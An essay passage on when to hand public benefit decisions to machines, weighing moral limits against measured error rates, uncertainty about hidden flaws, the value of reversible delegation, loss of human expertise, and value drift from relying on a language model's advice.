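The opposite mistake is to defend a moral limit without checking what harm it does. Suppose the legislature reserves all benefit decisions for officials on grounds of dignity when only the original machine exists, and treats the matter as closed. Ten years later the improved machine is available, and for every 10,000 claims the rule now causes 320 wrongful refusals that the machine would have avoided. Nobody notices, because the legislature didn't think a moral rule needed checking against results. It might keep the rule even if it knew, but a family that lost its home because of the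 rule could fairly complain that no one had checked.

Both mistakes are easy to avoid in principle. People who propose a limit can say what would make them drop it. If nothing would, they can say how much harm they would accept from the limit and who would suffer it. In practice, campaigners have a strong incentive to use whichever argument is more persuasive at the time.

### When nobody is sure

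So far the error rates have been known. Suppose instead that the improved machine has done well in its tests, but the agency thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would make its yearly loss 2,000 units higher than the officials'. With 10,000 claims a year, the expected gain from switching is:

0.7 × 1,200 − 0.3 × 2,000 = 240

That brings the implied sacrifice back down to 0.024. While doubts about a machine's competence remain, people who care about process value have less to give up by choosing a human decision.

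An official can also be unsure about the moral question. If she sees a 50% chance that claimants lose something when a machine decides, and thinks that loss would be as bad as 0.1 of a wrongful grant per claim, the expected loss is 0.05. This is more than the 0.024 she can expect to gain by switching now, so she should keep the officials for now. But it is less than the 0.12 gained if the machine works, so she should switch if she becomes sure that it does.

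This way of thinking assumes the common scale that Tasioulas rejects, and it can give contradictory answers when wrongs are absolute. If a 1 per cent chance that machine decisions are absolutely wrong outweighs any number of families, the agency must never use the machine. But there may also be a 1 per cent chance that it is absolutely wrong to refuse a family in need when the refusal could have been avoided, and by the same reasoning the agency must never keep the officials. The sum is useful for someone who thinks a human decision has some limited value but is unsure how much.

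### Decisions to delegate that can be undone

Uncertainty matters less when the agency can reverse its decision. If it would discover the flaw within a month and bring back the officials, the loss from the flaw would be about 167 units instead of 2,000, and the expected gain from trying the machine would be about 790 units instead of 240. On these figures, the ability to reverse the decision is worth about 550 units a year, so the agency should be willing to give up as much as that to keep its officials in practice.

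People who can make these decisions may be needed even if the machine never makes a mistake. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat mentions energy crises and the risk of climate collapse, and asks what happens "if the lights go out". A benefits agency with no one left who can assess a claim would then have to stop paying people, probably just when more of them needed help.

Taking back the power to decide doesn't undo decisions already made. The agency can stop using the machine within a month, but it can't give a family back the home it lost or a burglar the year he shouldn't have spent in prison. It therefore makes sense to try machines first on decisions that people can correct later, such as grants. But waiting also does irreversible harm. If a hospital spends five years testing a better diagnostic program before using it, some patients the program could have saved will die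 in the meantime.

A delegation can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that people who treat a language model's advice as neutral may take on its values without realising it. Legislators who had relied for years on a model that gave heavy weight to wrongful payments might come to think that *r* should be 1 and not 3. They would still have the legal power to remove the model, but they would be judging it by a standard they had learned from it, so it would probably meet that standard.

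How much people hand over also matters. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers when to delegate to an AI whose aims differ somewhat from ours. Greater competence can make up for the difference, just as a doctor who cares too much about finishing on time is still worth consulting about a rash because she knows so much more than we do. But the paper finds that delegating everything requires almost perfectly matching aims, even if the AI's reasoning is transparent.

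Limited delegation that people can take back should therefore appeal to both camps. It protects those who argue from competence against a machine that turns out to decide badly, and it leaves people with authority over the machine, which matters to those who argue from moral values. But people must be able to use that authority. A contract that lets an agency stop using the machine at a month's notice is little help if training an official to take over takes a year.
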